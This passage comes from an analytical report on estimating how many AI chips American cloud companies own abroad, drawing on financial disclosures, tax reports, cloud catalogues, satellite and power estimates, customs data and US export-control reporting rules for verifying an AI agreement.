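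The tables also leave out leases that haven't begun. A company that has signed a lease on a data center due to open abroad next year has no asset to list yet, so its foreign share could jump when the lease starts.

### An estimate for Oracle

Oracle publishes the clearest table of the five companies. The table leaves out goodwill and names three foreign countries, and Oracle has almost no warehouses. Epoch AI put Oracle's holdings at just over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The foreign share of Oracle's assets was 24.4% on its May 2025 balance sheet and 22.9% on its May 2026 balance sheet, so 23% is a fair estimate for the end of 2025.

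If Oracle's AI chips were spread across countries like the rest of its assets, about 230,000 H100-equivalents would have been abroad. Most of Oracle's AI chips are recent, so its recent asset growth is also relevant. That gives nearly the same estimate, since 23% of the assets Oracle added between May 2024 and May 2026 were outside the United States.

The assumption that chips are spread like other assets is the weak point, and it is possible to vary it. Let *f* be the share of assets abroad, and let *k* be the number of AI chips per dollar of assets abroad, divided by the number per dollar of assets in the United States. Then:

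share of chips abroad = k × f ÷ (k × f + 1 − f)

If *k* is 1, the share of chips equals the share of assets. If a dollar of Oracle's assets abroad comes with half as many AI chips as a dollar at home, *k* is 0.5 and the share of chips is 0.115 ÷ (0.115 + 0.77) = 13%.

| AI chips per dollar of assets abroad, relative to the US | Share of Oracle's chips abroad | H100-equivalents abroad |
|---|---|---|
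| A quarter as many | 7% | 70,000 |
| Half as many | 13% | 130,000 |
| The same | 23% | 230,000 |
| One and a half times as many | 31% | 310,000 |

The plain asset share probably overstates the number of chips abroad. Oracle's foreign cloud regions mainly serve businesses and governments that want databases and software close by, which requires ordinary servers and storage in many places. Its largest AI clusters are in the United States, where it equips sites for OpenAI, the best known of which is in Abilene, Texas. Sales of cloud infrastructure, the business that rents out AI chips, rose 77% in fiscal 2026, and customers in the Americas accounted for 82% of the growth in Oracle's total revenue. These figures are only indirect evidence of where the chips are, because an American customer can rent chips in another country.

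Some evidence points the other way. Oracle's assets in the unnamed "other countries" rose by 168% in fiscal 2026, while its US assets rose by 126%. Its revenue from those other countries rose by only 9%. Oracle may be building ahead of local demand, but the gap is also consistent with Oracle installing AI chips in places like Malaysia for customers elsewhere. Some of the US spending has also gone into unfinished sites that hold few chips so far, which would make the number of chips per dollar in the US lower now than it will be later.

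The most likely range seems to be 130,000 to 230,000, though 70,000 and 310,000 are both possible. All four figures also depend on Epoch AI's total for Oracle, which is itself uncertain.

The method is much less reliable for single countries. In May 2026, the United Kingdom had 2.9% of Oracle's assets, which would translate to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and Germany had 1.8%, which would translate to about 18,000. But a British region that Oracle built for banks might contain a few hundred accelerators, and one big AI customer could raise that to tens of thousands. Oracle's other foreign assets would translate to about 158,000 H100-equivalents, which might be spread across thirty countries or mostly in one.

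If a quarter of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents were abroad, that would be 1.25 million, more than Oracle owns worldwide. If Google had half as many AI chips per dollar abroad as at home, it would still have about 700,000 outside the United States. The accounts give no way to choose between these figures.

### Country-by-country tax reports

Large multinationals also file a more detailed breakdown that is not public. Since 2016, most major economies have required a country-by-country report from any group with annual revenue of about €750 million or more. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, designed the standard for these reports to combat tax avoidance. The US version, Form 8975, applies from $850 million. All five cloud companies are far above both thresholds, but smaller chip owners, such as Aolani, probably fall below them.

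For each tax jurisdiction, the group reports its revenue, profit before tax, income tax paid and owed, capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees, and the net book value of its tangible assets other than cash. It also lists the companies it has there and their main activities. Microsoft's report should therefore give a figure for physical assets, without goodwill, in the UAE, Ireland, Japan and every other place where it has a taxable presence. Its annual report does not give these figures.

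The jurisdiction is where each company in the group is resident for tax purposes, except that a foreign taxable branch's assets go under the country where the branch is. This matches physical location much more closely than Microsoft's public table does. A Delaware company's data center in Oslo would normally be a taxable branch, so its racks would appear under Norway. But if an Irish subsidiary owned racks in a Paris building run by a French sister company, and the group judged that the Irish company had no taxable branch in France, the racks would appear under Ireland.

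The parent company files the report with its own tax authority, which for the five companies is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS passes it to tax authorities in countries where the group operates, if they have an exchange agreement with the United States. Those authorities may use it to assess tax risks and compile statistics, and must keep it confidential. US law also bars the IRS from sharing tax returns with other agencies except for listed purposes, so even the Commerce Department could not get Microsoft's report just by asking. An agreement on AI chips would need a new legal basis, or the companies' consent, before inspectors could see the reports.

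The published versions of these reports don't show each company's tangible assets by country. The IRS releases country totals for all American groups together, years late, so a cloud company's data centers are mixed with oil platforms and car factories. The European Union now requires large multinationals to publish reports, but the required items don't include tangible assets. Under a change in US accounting rules, companies have also begun to disclose taxes by country. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Platforms Reveals First Foreign Corporate Tax Bills* (2026) reports that Meta paid income taxes of $884 million in Brazil, $652 million in India and $567 million in Ireland in 2025. Of the three, Meta has long run its own data centers only in Ireland. Tax payments follow profits, so they don't show where the servers are.

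If inspectors did get the confidential reports, they could use them to work out the maximum number of chips a company could own in a country. For example, a company that reports $50 million of tangible assets in Qatar can own at most about 1,250 new H100s there at $40,000 each. If it declared 5,000, the declaration would be wrong or would include chips that the company rents. The test is weaker for old chips, because a company could own any number of fully written-off chips with a book value of zero.

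The reports are much less useful for finding chips that a state has left out of its declaration. Suppose the same company reports $3 billion of tangible assets in the UAE, and the declaration lists chips worth $270 million. The remaining $2.73 billion may be buildings, cooling equipment and ordinary servers, but it could also pay for 68,000 undeclared H100s. An inspector could ask the company to account for the difference, item by item, from its own equipment records, but the check would then depend on those records rather than on the reports.

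The reports can also be out of date by the time they are filed. Under the OECD standard, a group has up to 12 months after its financial year ends to file, and foreign tax authorities may wait another three months for their copy. Oracle's assets more than doubled in the 12 months to May 2026, so a report filed at the deadline could cover less than half of what the company owned by the time it was filed.

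## What can outsiders infer about location?

Researchers and foreign inspectors who cannot see a company's equipment records or tax reports can still look for other evidence of where its chips are. Cloud companies advertise what customers can rent in each region, large data centers need permits and a great deal of power, and servers cross borders with customs papers. Nobody collects this evidence to count chips, and each kind misses different chips.

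### Cloud catalogues

Customers who rent an accelerator choose the region it runs in, so cloud companies publish which models each region offers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used these listings in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They recorded each region's country and whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia models there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. The best model on offer was usually an A100 or a V100, which dates from 2017.

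| Place | Cloud regions | Regions with GPUs | Best Nvidia model offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | H100, in 8 regions |
| China, without Hong Kong | 36 | 27 | A100 |
| European Union | 34 | 11 | H100, in 1 region (Netherlands) |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | A100 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | A100 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | V100 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | V100 |
| UAE | 3 | 0 | None |
| Bahrain and Qatar | 3 | 0 | None |
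| Norway | 1 | 0 | None |

China has more regions with GPUs than the United States in this table, though American companies own far more computing power. The table counts each region once, however many chips it holds. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscale cloud companies, to learn how many GPUs regions hold. None would or could give a number, and the companies treat the distribution of GPUs among their regions as highly confidential. The interviewees broadly agreed that a region in the United States probably has more GPUs of a given model than a region elsewhere that offers the same one.

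A count of zero is also hard to interpret. The census found no GPUs for rent in the UAE, where Microsoft began its current expansion in 2023. Microsoft may not have installed any by that October, or it may have reserved them for a few large customers and left them out of the public catalogue. The zeros for Belgium and Finland, where Google has data centers, don't rule out TPUs, Google's main accelerator, because the census didn't count them.

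A later census covers nine providers with about 70% of the world market. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权*, use it to ask which countries have "compute sovereignty", and they separate three levels:

- how much AI computing stands on a country's territory
- the nationality of the companies that own the data centers
- the nationality of the companies that sell the accelerators

The territorial level matches a count by territory. The level of data center ownership comes close to a count by owner but differs because Microsoft resells Nscale's computing through Azure, and a catalogue would list such chips as Microsoft's. The vendor level matches none of the counting rules, and none of the three levels matches a count by user.

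ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists the three added providers as Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, all European. It reports that 132 of the 225 regions had accelerators, and that these were in 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the European Union 27, which leaves 57 for the rest of the world. In 24 countries the hardware was good enough for training models, while the other nine had only chips suited to running finished ones. All 33 countries therefore have some public AI computing on their territory, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have any in data centers owned by domestic companies.

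The number of European regions with accelerators rose from 11 to 27 between the two censuses, but part of the rise probably comes from adding three European companies to the sample, so the two counts don't give a reliable growth rate.

The OECD has since automated the work. Its software queries the providers' public interfaces and records which chips are on offer in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region. It then sorts zones into tiers by the best chip available in each. The top tier includes both the A100, from 2020, and the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which performs about eight times as many 8-bit operations per second. The OECD warns that its data show which GPUs are available but not how many.

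For counting American chips abroad, the gaps in coverage matter as much as the missing quantities. The OECD plans to add Oracle but has not yet done so, and Meta has no public cloud to catalogue. Those two companies owned about 3.3 million of the five companies' 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 23%. Catalogues are still useful for catching false declarations. If a state claimed to have no American-owned accelerators while Amazon was renting them out in its capital, an inspector could discover this in minutes.

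### Surveys of facilities

Surveys start from buildings instead of rental offers. Richardson and colleagues' review of 775 data center projects outside the United States is the broadest that records who operates them. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They followed up where it found nothing clear and checked their entries, both by hand. The resulting dataset covers 123 countries and $360 billion of existing and planned investment, with 26 variables for each project.

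The American companies' 48% share of the sample comes to about $173 billion. The operators of another 36% are unknown, so the true American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. For projects reported to involve AI, 25% is unidentified, and the American share could be from 56% to 81%. American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries by value, and Chinese companies in eight.

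The paper also states that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment, a figure that appears to add the American 48% to a Chinese 5%. But the 5% includes Chinese companies' data centers in China. Chinese companies operated only 1% outside China, so the foreign share is nearer 49%.

To estimate how much of the world's computing the US government could reach through either territory or American operators, Richardson and colleagues combined their result with a market research estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States:

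0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

With the 56% share for AI projects, the result is 80%. However, the 54% US share comes from a study of hyperscale data centers in general, and the customs-based estimate for AI computing alone is 72%. Using 72%, the reach would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.56 = 88%. This is probably too high, since much of the remaining 28% is in China and the review found few Chinese projects.

The main error in the review comes from searching for "sovereign" projects, which favors those that a government or company advertised. The search misses accelerators that a cloud company quietly adds to a building it opened in 2015, because they don't create a new project. The researchers also counted planned sites in full, although 12% of the projects, and 30% of those in Malaysia, had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations.

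Epoch AI's survey is narrower and measures computing directly. It covers 99 AI data centers, mostly in the United States, and Epoch AI says their equipment could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The researchers find sites through news, company announcements and older databases, then confirm each one with satellite images and permits. They set a lower size threshold abroad than in the United States to make the coverage more even. Two of the foreign sites are DayOne's campuses in Johor.

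Finding a chip's owner has proved easier than finding the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors could enforce an AI agreement, notes that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owner, but had identified the facilities for only 15%. Coverage has since improved, and Epoch AI estimates that its survey included 46% of the world's working AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Even so, a team that does this full time has probably located less than half of the world's AI computing, though nobody is trying to hide most of it.

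### From megawatts to chips

If the power of a site is known, it limits how many chips can run there. The calculation has three steps, following Epoch AI's method. Dividing the site's total power by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to the power of the computing equipment, takes out cooling and other building loads. Dividing the result by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying by the chip's performance relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents:

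H100-equivalents = site power ÷ PUE ÷ equipment power per chip × performance per chip

The number of AI chips that a 100-megawatt site abroad can power depends on the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and the power needed per chip. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most others. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other equipment, such as storage and networking between servers, which makes 1.45 kilowatts. Each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks draws 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to account for all other equipment, which makes 2.09 kilowatts.

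| Chips at the site | Equipment power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Total at a PUE of 1.4 | Total at a PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.93 kW | 0.315 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 1 | 49,000 | 57,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.09 kW | 2.5 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

The PUE changes the estimated chip count by a sixth, and the chip model changes it about fourfold. The opening date narrows the range of likely models, because a site that opened in 2026 is unlikely to be full of A100s. Epoch AI usually infers the model from what the owner was buying a quarter before the site opened, which works only if the owner is known.

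Epoch AI's estimates for real sites differ by a similar amount:

| Site | Chip owner | Equipment power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

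A megawatt in Abilene therefore supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Computing per megawatt can also change over time at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Nebraska site will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028, or 2,290 per megawatt, as newer TPUs arrive. An inspector still using the 2026 ratio would then miss almost two-thirds of the site's computing.

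Analysts can use satellite images to estimate a data center's power when no company has published it. Modern AI data centers give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside, on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and uses the result to estimate the power of the equipment inside. One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gave a total of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit document.

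Power estimates made from images are not always accurate. Epoch AI expects its estimate of equipment power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A hyperscaler's 100-megawatt site has about 83 megawatts of equipment, so an estimate from images could easily come out at 60 or 117 megawatts. If the site held Blackwell chips, its true capacity would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the estimate could range from about 71,000 to 140,000. Misidentifying the type of cooling causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

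Permits help catch such mistakes. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists their number and capacity, and often the facility's owner. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources that put each building at 139 to 190 megawatts, and it chose 147. Other countries publish less, and the amount varies between local governments. In the Gulf or Southeast Asia, an outsider may have only the images and a company announcement.

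Electricity bills would show a data center's average power use, from which outsiders could estimate its capacity. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so an average draw of 60 megawatts would suggest a capacity of 75 to 100 megawatts.

All of these calculations assume that the equipment consists of AI servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images can at least show whether a site is in use, because running chips keep a building at a steady temperature all day. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

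### Customs statistics

Trade figures come closest to following the hardware itself. Nearly every customs authority classifies goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes that is the same everywhere for the first six digits. No code is reserved for AI chips, and AI hardware usually falls under one of these:

| Code | Official category | AI hardware it can include | Other goods under the same code |
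|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards | Other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | GPU boards and server trays | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips before assembly | Processors for phones, cars and much else |

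Because a server maker imports boards and exports servers, the same GPU can be recorded under three of these codes on the way to its data center. Adding up the trade under all the codes for all countries would count it several times.

Value per kilogram can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Aolani's planned racks for ByteDance would have cost about $5 million each. A rack of 72 chips weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so each would have cost about $3,600 per kilogram. An ordinary server that costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kilograms works out to $400 per kilogram. If a country's server imports averaged $2,000 per kilogram and consisted only of these two products, AI racks would make up half the weight and 90% of the value. Real shipments are more varied, and memory prices alone can move the average, but a jump from $400 to $2,000 would be hard to explain without AI hardware.

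Taiwan's monthly export statistics, which are broken down by product and destination, are the most useful because so much of the world's AI hardware ships from there. Taiwan exported about $192 billion of data-processing machines in the first eight months of 2026. Aolani's entire $2.5 billion order would be only about 1% of that, so outsiders have to look at exports to a single destination.

Taiwan's exports of AI hardware to Malaysia overstate how much of it stays there. These shipments jumped several-fold in the spring of 2025, shortly before a US rule that would have capped chip sales to many countries was due to take effect. Buyers may have been stocking up for local data centers, but Taiwanese companies also build servers in Malaysia. Wiwynn, which makes servers for large cloud companies, has a plant in Johor, so some of the boards that arrive from Taiwan leave again in finished racks.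 An estimate of what stayed in the country has to subtract those exports, but subtracting their full value removes too much, because a finished rack is worth more than the imported boards inside it.

Hardware can also leave a country without a correct record. Gigabyte servers reportedly turned up in Shanghai, but Taiwan's export figures would still count them as shipped to Malaysia.

In the Gulf, outsiders have trouble telling buyers apart. At Aolani's price of about $70,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the rack, Microsoft's 5,000 to 7,500 licensed GB300 GPUs would cost $350 million to $525 million. The roughly 35,000 that the United States has approved for G42 would cost about $2.5 billion. An extra $400 million of Taiwanese exports to the UAE could therefore be Microsoft's order or a sixth of G42's. It could also be hardware passing through Dubai, a large re-export center, to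 a third country. And if the server maker assembled Microsoft's racks in Mexico, Taiwan's export figures for the UAE would not include them.

European trade figures tend to list goods under the wrong country. A rack that enters the EU at Rotterdam or Amsterdam's airport and continues by truck to Sweden may appear as an export to the Netherlands, which trade economists call the Rotterdam effect. Foxconn also assembles servers in the Czech Republic, so a GPU that ends up in Ireland may first have counted as a Czech import of computer parts. These errors largely cancel out across the EU, so the EU total is more reliable than the figure for any one member.

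Trade statistics do not record who owns imported AI hardware, so they can be used to estimate how much of it entered a country, but not what share belongs to American companies.

### Finding an undeclared cluster

Suppose an American cloud company installs 40,000 Blackwell chips in another country, and neither that country nor the United States declares them. The chips amount to 100,000 H100-equivalents, need about 100 megawatts and cost around $2.8 billion. The company's annual accounts would not name the country, since $2.8 billion is far below the thresholds that Amazon and Microsoft use for naming one. If one customer has reserved all the chips, the cloud catalogue may not list them either.

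The most promising combination is Taiwan's export statistics and a search of commercial satellite images. The two sources are independent of each other and of the governments that omitted the chips from their declarations. If the host country and the United States both made false declarations, Taiwan's records would not change unless Taiwan joined in.

Whether import records or the buildings themselves would first reveal the site depends on the country. In Bahrain, an extra $2.8 billion of server imports would stand out, and inspectors would then know to look for the building. In Malaysia, the imports might be hard to distinguish from parts for server factories, so it would be better to start from the buildings. Malaysia has 55 operating data centers, few enough to check every one against the declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts,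 or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and this site would be ten times that size.

Establishing that a US company owns the cluster is harder. Building design is sometimes a clue. After reading that Amazon had sites in one Mississippi county, Epoch AI identified the buildings on satellite images by comparing them with an Amazon data center in Indiana. This method fails when a company rents halls from a local landlord instead of building to its own standard design. Investigators would then need the tenant's name from a lease, a permit or a supplier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could expose a hidden site. Outsiders can read the public statements, but they would need the supplier's consent or a legal order to see the private documents.

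A company that wanted to hide the chips would probably not construct a new building, since it could place them in a data center that the host had already declared as an ordinary cloud site. The power calculation would then give only an upper limit on the number of chips. If the host declared 10,000 Blackwell chips at the 100-megawatt site, they would use about 25 megawatts, and the remaining 75 could run ordinary servers or 30,000 undeclared chips. Neither images nor trade data would show which it was, but a surge in imports without a matching new site would be a good reason to ask for an inspection.

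Spreading the chips over many small sites would also make them harder to find by satellite. Below 10 megawatts a data center looks more like other buildings, and a small one has fewer employees who might talk. But the company would need more than ten such sites for this cluster, all with power, cooling and fast connections, and the imports would still total $2.8 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if an agreement's threshold falls far enough, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of enforcement do. They also argue that the search need not be permanent, because if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips acquired before the agreement began.

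## What do governments already record?

Governments can make companies report where chips go, so they don't have to rely on estimates. The United States has the widest reach. Its export rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even after a server maker builds them into racks (The National Law Review, 2026). BIS, the US export control agency, can require a license or a report when Foxconn ships a rack from Taiwan to Malaysia, even though the rack never passes through an American port.

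US export rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, in which equipment gets a new user or a new use. Whether BIS learns of any of these movements depends on the product, the country and the recipient. The US government has changed these conditions several times since January 2025, so what it knows about American chips abroad depends on when they shipped.

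### The location limits of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came closer than any other US rule to requiring a count by country. It required a license to send advanced chips to any destination. BIS argued that every export adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is reliable and the country is an ally. But it also expected that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, so it offered large companies that met its security conditions a general approval in place of separate licenses, and limited the share of their computing power they could place abroad.

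An American company with this approval would have had to keep at least 50% of its total AI computing power in the United States, and at least 75% in the United States and 18 close allies together. It could have placed no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The allies included Britain, Japan, Norway and Taiwan, but not Portugal, India, Malaysia or the UAE. Applied to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the limits work out as follows, in H100-equivalents:

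| Company | Total owned | Most allowed outside the US | Most allowed outside the US and the 18 allies | Most allowed in any one country outside that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 350,000 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 1.75 million | 875,000 | 245,000 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 625,000 | 175,000 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.15 million | 575,000 | 161,000 |
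| Oracle | 1.0 million | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |

Microsoft's installed and licensed chips in the UAE come to at most 25,800 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the 245,000 its limit allowed there. The five companies together could have put about a million H100-equivalents in Malaysia, because the percentage limits applied to each company separately.

To show that it met the limits, a company would have had to add up its chips in every country in a common unit. It would also have needed its US total, because every limit is a share of its worldwide total. None of the five companies publishes these totals. Shipping records alone would not have been enough to calculate them, because the company would also have had to track the chips it retired. For example, a company with a million H100-equivalents, 70,000 of them in India, is exactly at the 7% limit. If it scraps 100,000 H100-equivalents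 of old chips in Ohio, India's share rises to 7.8%, and the company is over the limit without having shipped anything.

No company ever had to do this, because on May 13, 2025, two days before compliance was to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, but in the meantime BIS applied it only to a much shorter list of countries.

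BIS also never adopted a proposal to count chips inside the United States. The September 2024 proposal would have required companies to report every quarter on computing clusters the size of roughly 100,000 H100s or larger, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Export rules don't apply to chips that stay in the United States, so export records leave out most of the American total.

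### License-free chips in the UAE

A July 2026 rule reduced the information the US government receives about advanced chips sent to the UAE. Until then, Microsoft needed a license for each batch it sent there. The rule, as printed in the Federal Register, lets eight American companies and their subsidiaries receive these chips in the UAE without a license: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. UAE government agencies are also exempt, as are G42 and Core42, at least until April 2027.

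BIS expects the change to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, across all kinds of goods. Each application for chips would have given BIS the product, quantity and recipient before anything shipped. The rule doesn't require a report in place of the application.

Exporters must still file an electronic declaration for goods that leave the United States, giving the recipient, destination country, product code and value. They don't file one for a rack that ships directly from a factory in Taiwan or Mexico to Abu Dhabi. BIS would have to ask Microsoft or its suppliers for those missing figures. It could do so because companies must keep their export records for five years and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE.

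The exemption requires the final recipient and every end user to be on the approved list, but the purchaser and any intermediary, such as a server maker, can be anyone. The invoice therefore doesn't have to name an approved company, and an official working from sales records might not realize that a shipment is Microsoft's.

### Monthly reports on shipments to five countries

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of November 19, 2026, sets up the first regular US reports on American-owned chips abroad. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other places to let chips leak to China. A company is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files monthly reports under new section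 743.10 of the regulations.

Suppliers to an American cloud company therefore file a report instead of a license application. If Foxconn sells a rack to Oracle's Malaysian subsidiary, it reports the shipment. If it sells the same rack to a Malaysian company, it must apply for a license. BIS gets a record either way, but a report covers a shipment that has taken place, while an application covers one that may take place, as with Microsoft's licensed GB300s in the UAE.

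The National Law Review lists the contents of a report. An invented example for 100 racks of Nvidia GB300s would look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | Foxconn; Oracle's Malaysian subsidiary |
| Their ultimate parents | Foxconn's parent in Taiwan; Oracle Corporation, United States |
| Ultimate destination | Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None |
| Export control classification | 4A090.a (computers containing the most powerful chips) |
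| Product name and stock code | GB300 NVL72 rack |
| TPP | 3,888,000 per rack |
| Quantity | 100 |
| Transaction date | December 10, 2026 |

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, in this case January 4, 2027. That is much sooner than the deadline for the tax reports that multinationals file, which can be up to a year after their accounts close. The first monthly reports, on shipments from November 19 to 30, were due on December 1.

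BIS could count the chips in the example without estimating prices, because the product name shows that each rack holds 72 GPUs. The 100 racks contain 7,200 GPUs, or about 18,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations. The TPP field is a poorer guide. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives approximate TPP values of 15,832 for an H100 and 3,888,000 for a GB300 rack, the figure in the table. By those values, the 100 racks equal about 24,600 H100s, 36% more than by the 8-bit measure, because TPP reflects the newer chips' 4-bit speed. An agreement that used these reports would have to choose one unit and apply it to everybody.

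Exporters have good reason to file the report, because the exemption depends on it. A supplier that doesn't file has made an unlicensed export, for which US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. At the $5 million a rack that Aolani's order implied, the 100 racks would be worth about $500 million, and the fine could reach $1 billion.

The reports would give BIS a list of sites if "destination" means a data center, but it more likely means a country. BIS calls the new requirement "destination-based", gives the five countries as the destinations, and uses the same word for China and the other countries under an arms embargo. Under that reading, the entry "Malaysia" satisfies the rule, and the 7,200 GPUs could be in any of the country's 55 operating data centers. The recipient's address might narrow the search, but it could be an office in Kuala Lumpur when the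 racks are in Johor. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027 and could still ask for the address of the building.

### What the reports leave out

The reports don't cover chips that arrived before November 19, 2026, so they also lack a starting count, which makes their total too low. Nobody has to report retired chips either, and that omission pushes the error the other way. Suppose American companies had 100,000 chips in Malaysia when the rule took effect and added 5,000 a month. After a year, the reports would add up to 60,000 chips, though 160,000 were there. After five years, they would add up to 300,000. If the companies had scrapped exactly 100,000 chips by then, the reports would match the true count only by coincidence. If they had scrapped 160,000, the reports would be 60,000 too high.

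They also cover only five countries, and the sites where American companies' plans are best documented are mostly elsewhere. The US government's information on new chips varies by place as follows:

| Where an American cloud company installs new chips | License needed? | What the US government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No, if the exporter reports | Monthly report |
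| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain | Yes | License application |
| UAE | No, for the eight listed companies | Export declaration, if the shipment leaves from the US |
| Western Europe, Japan, India | No | Export declaration, if the shipment leaves from the US |
| United States | No | Nothing under the export rules |

Most of the Gulf falls under an older license requirement, and BIS presumes approval for those licenses, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies in Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers without a license, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). No monthly report therefore covers Microsoft's own chips in European data centers or the ones it rents at Sines and Narvik.

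BIS could extend the reports without writing a new rule, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. But the list is for countries with a high risk of diversion, so the Norwegian government would probably object to being on it, even if the only practical effect were that American companies had to file a monthly form.

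Chips that move after delivery cause a different kind of error. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the requirement as covering shipments "to or within" the five countries, so it doesn't cover chips going out. If Oracle sends 20,000 chips from Malaysia to Japan, no report is due, and BIS's total for Malaysia stays 20,000 too high. If Oracle sends them to Singapore, a report adds 20,000 to Singapore's total but nothing subtracts them from Malaysia's, so BIS counts the chips twice. An official might notice that both parties on the Singapore report belong to Oracle. Moving racks from one Malaysian city to another would normally leave no record, since neither the user nor the use changes.

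A sale to a non-American owner is easier to spot. If Oracle sells the cluster to a Malaysian company, the buyer doesn't qualify for the exemption, so the sale needs a license. A takeover of the company that owns the chips is less clear, because only the shares change hands. An agreement that counted chips by owner would need to cover such takeovers.

Server factories such as Wiwynn's in Johor can cause double counting too. If a supplier reports boards sent there for Microsoft, and Wiwynn then reports the finished racks going to Microsoft's data center, the same chips appear in two reports. A manufacturing exemption may remove the first report in some cases. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, so nobody could reliably match the two reports.

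The five companies' shipments to themselves are the hardest to check. Amazon may send Trainium chips to its own region in Singapore, for example, and Google may do the same with TPUs. The duty to report falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under that wording, Amazon should report shipments between its own units, and both companies' most recent chips are powerful enough to fall under the rule. A company might argue, though, that moving its own property is not a "transaction". When Foxconn sells to Oracle, BIS can compare Foxconn's report with Oracle's purchase records, but for Amazon's own chips it would have only Amazon's figures, unless the contract manufacturer ships the racks and reports them itself.

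### Records of who rents the chips

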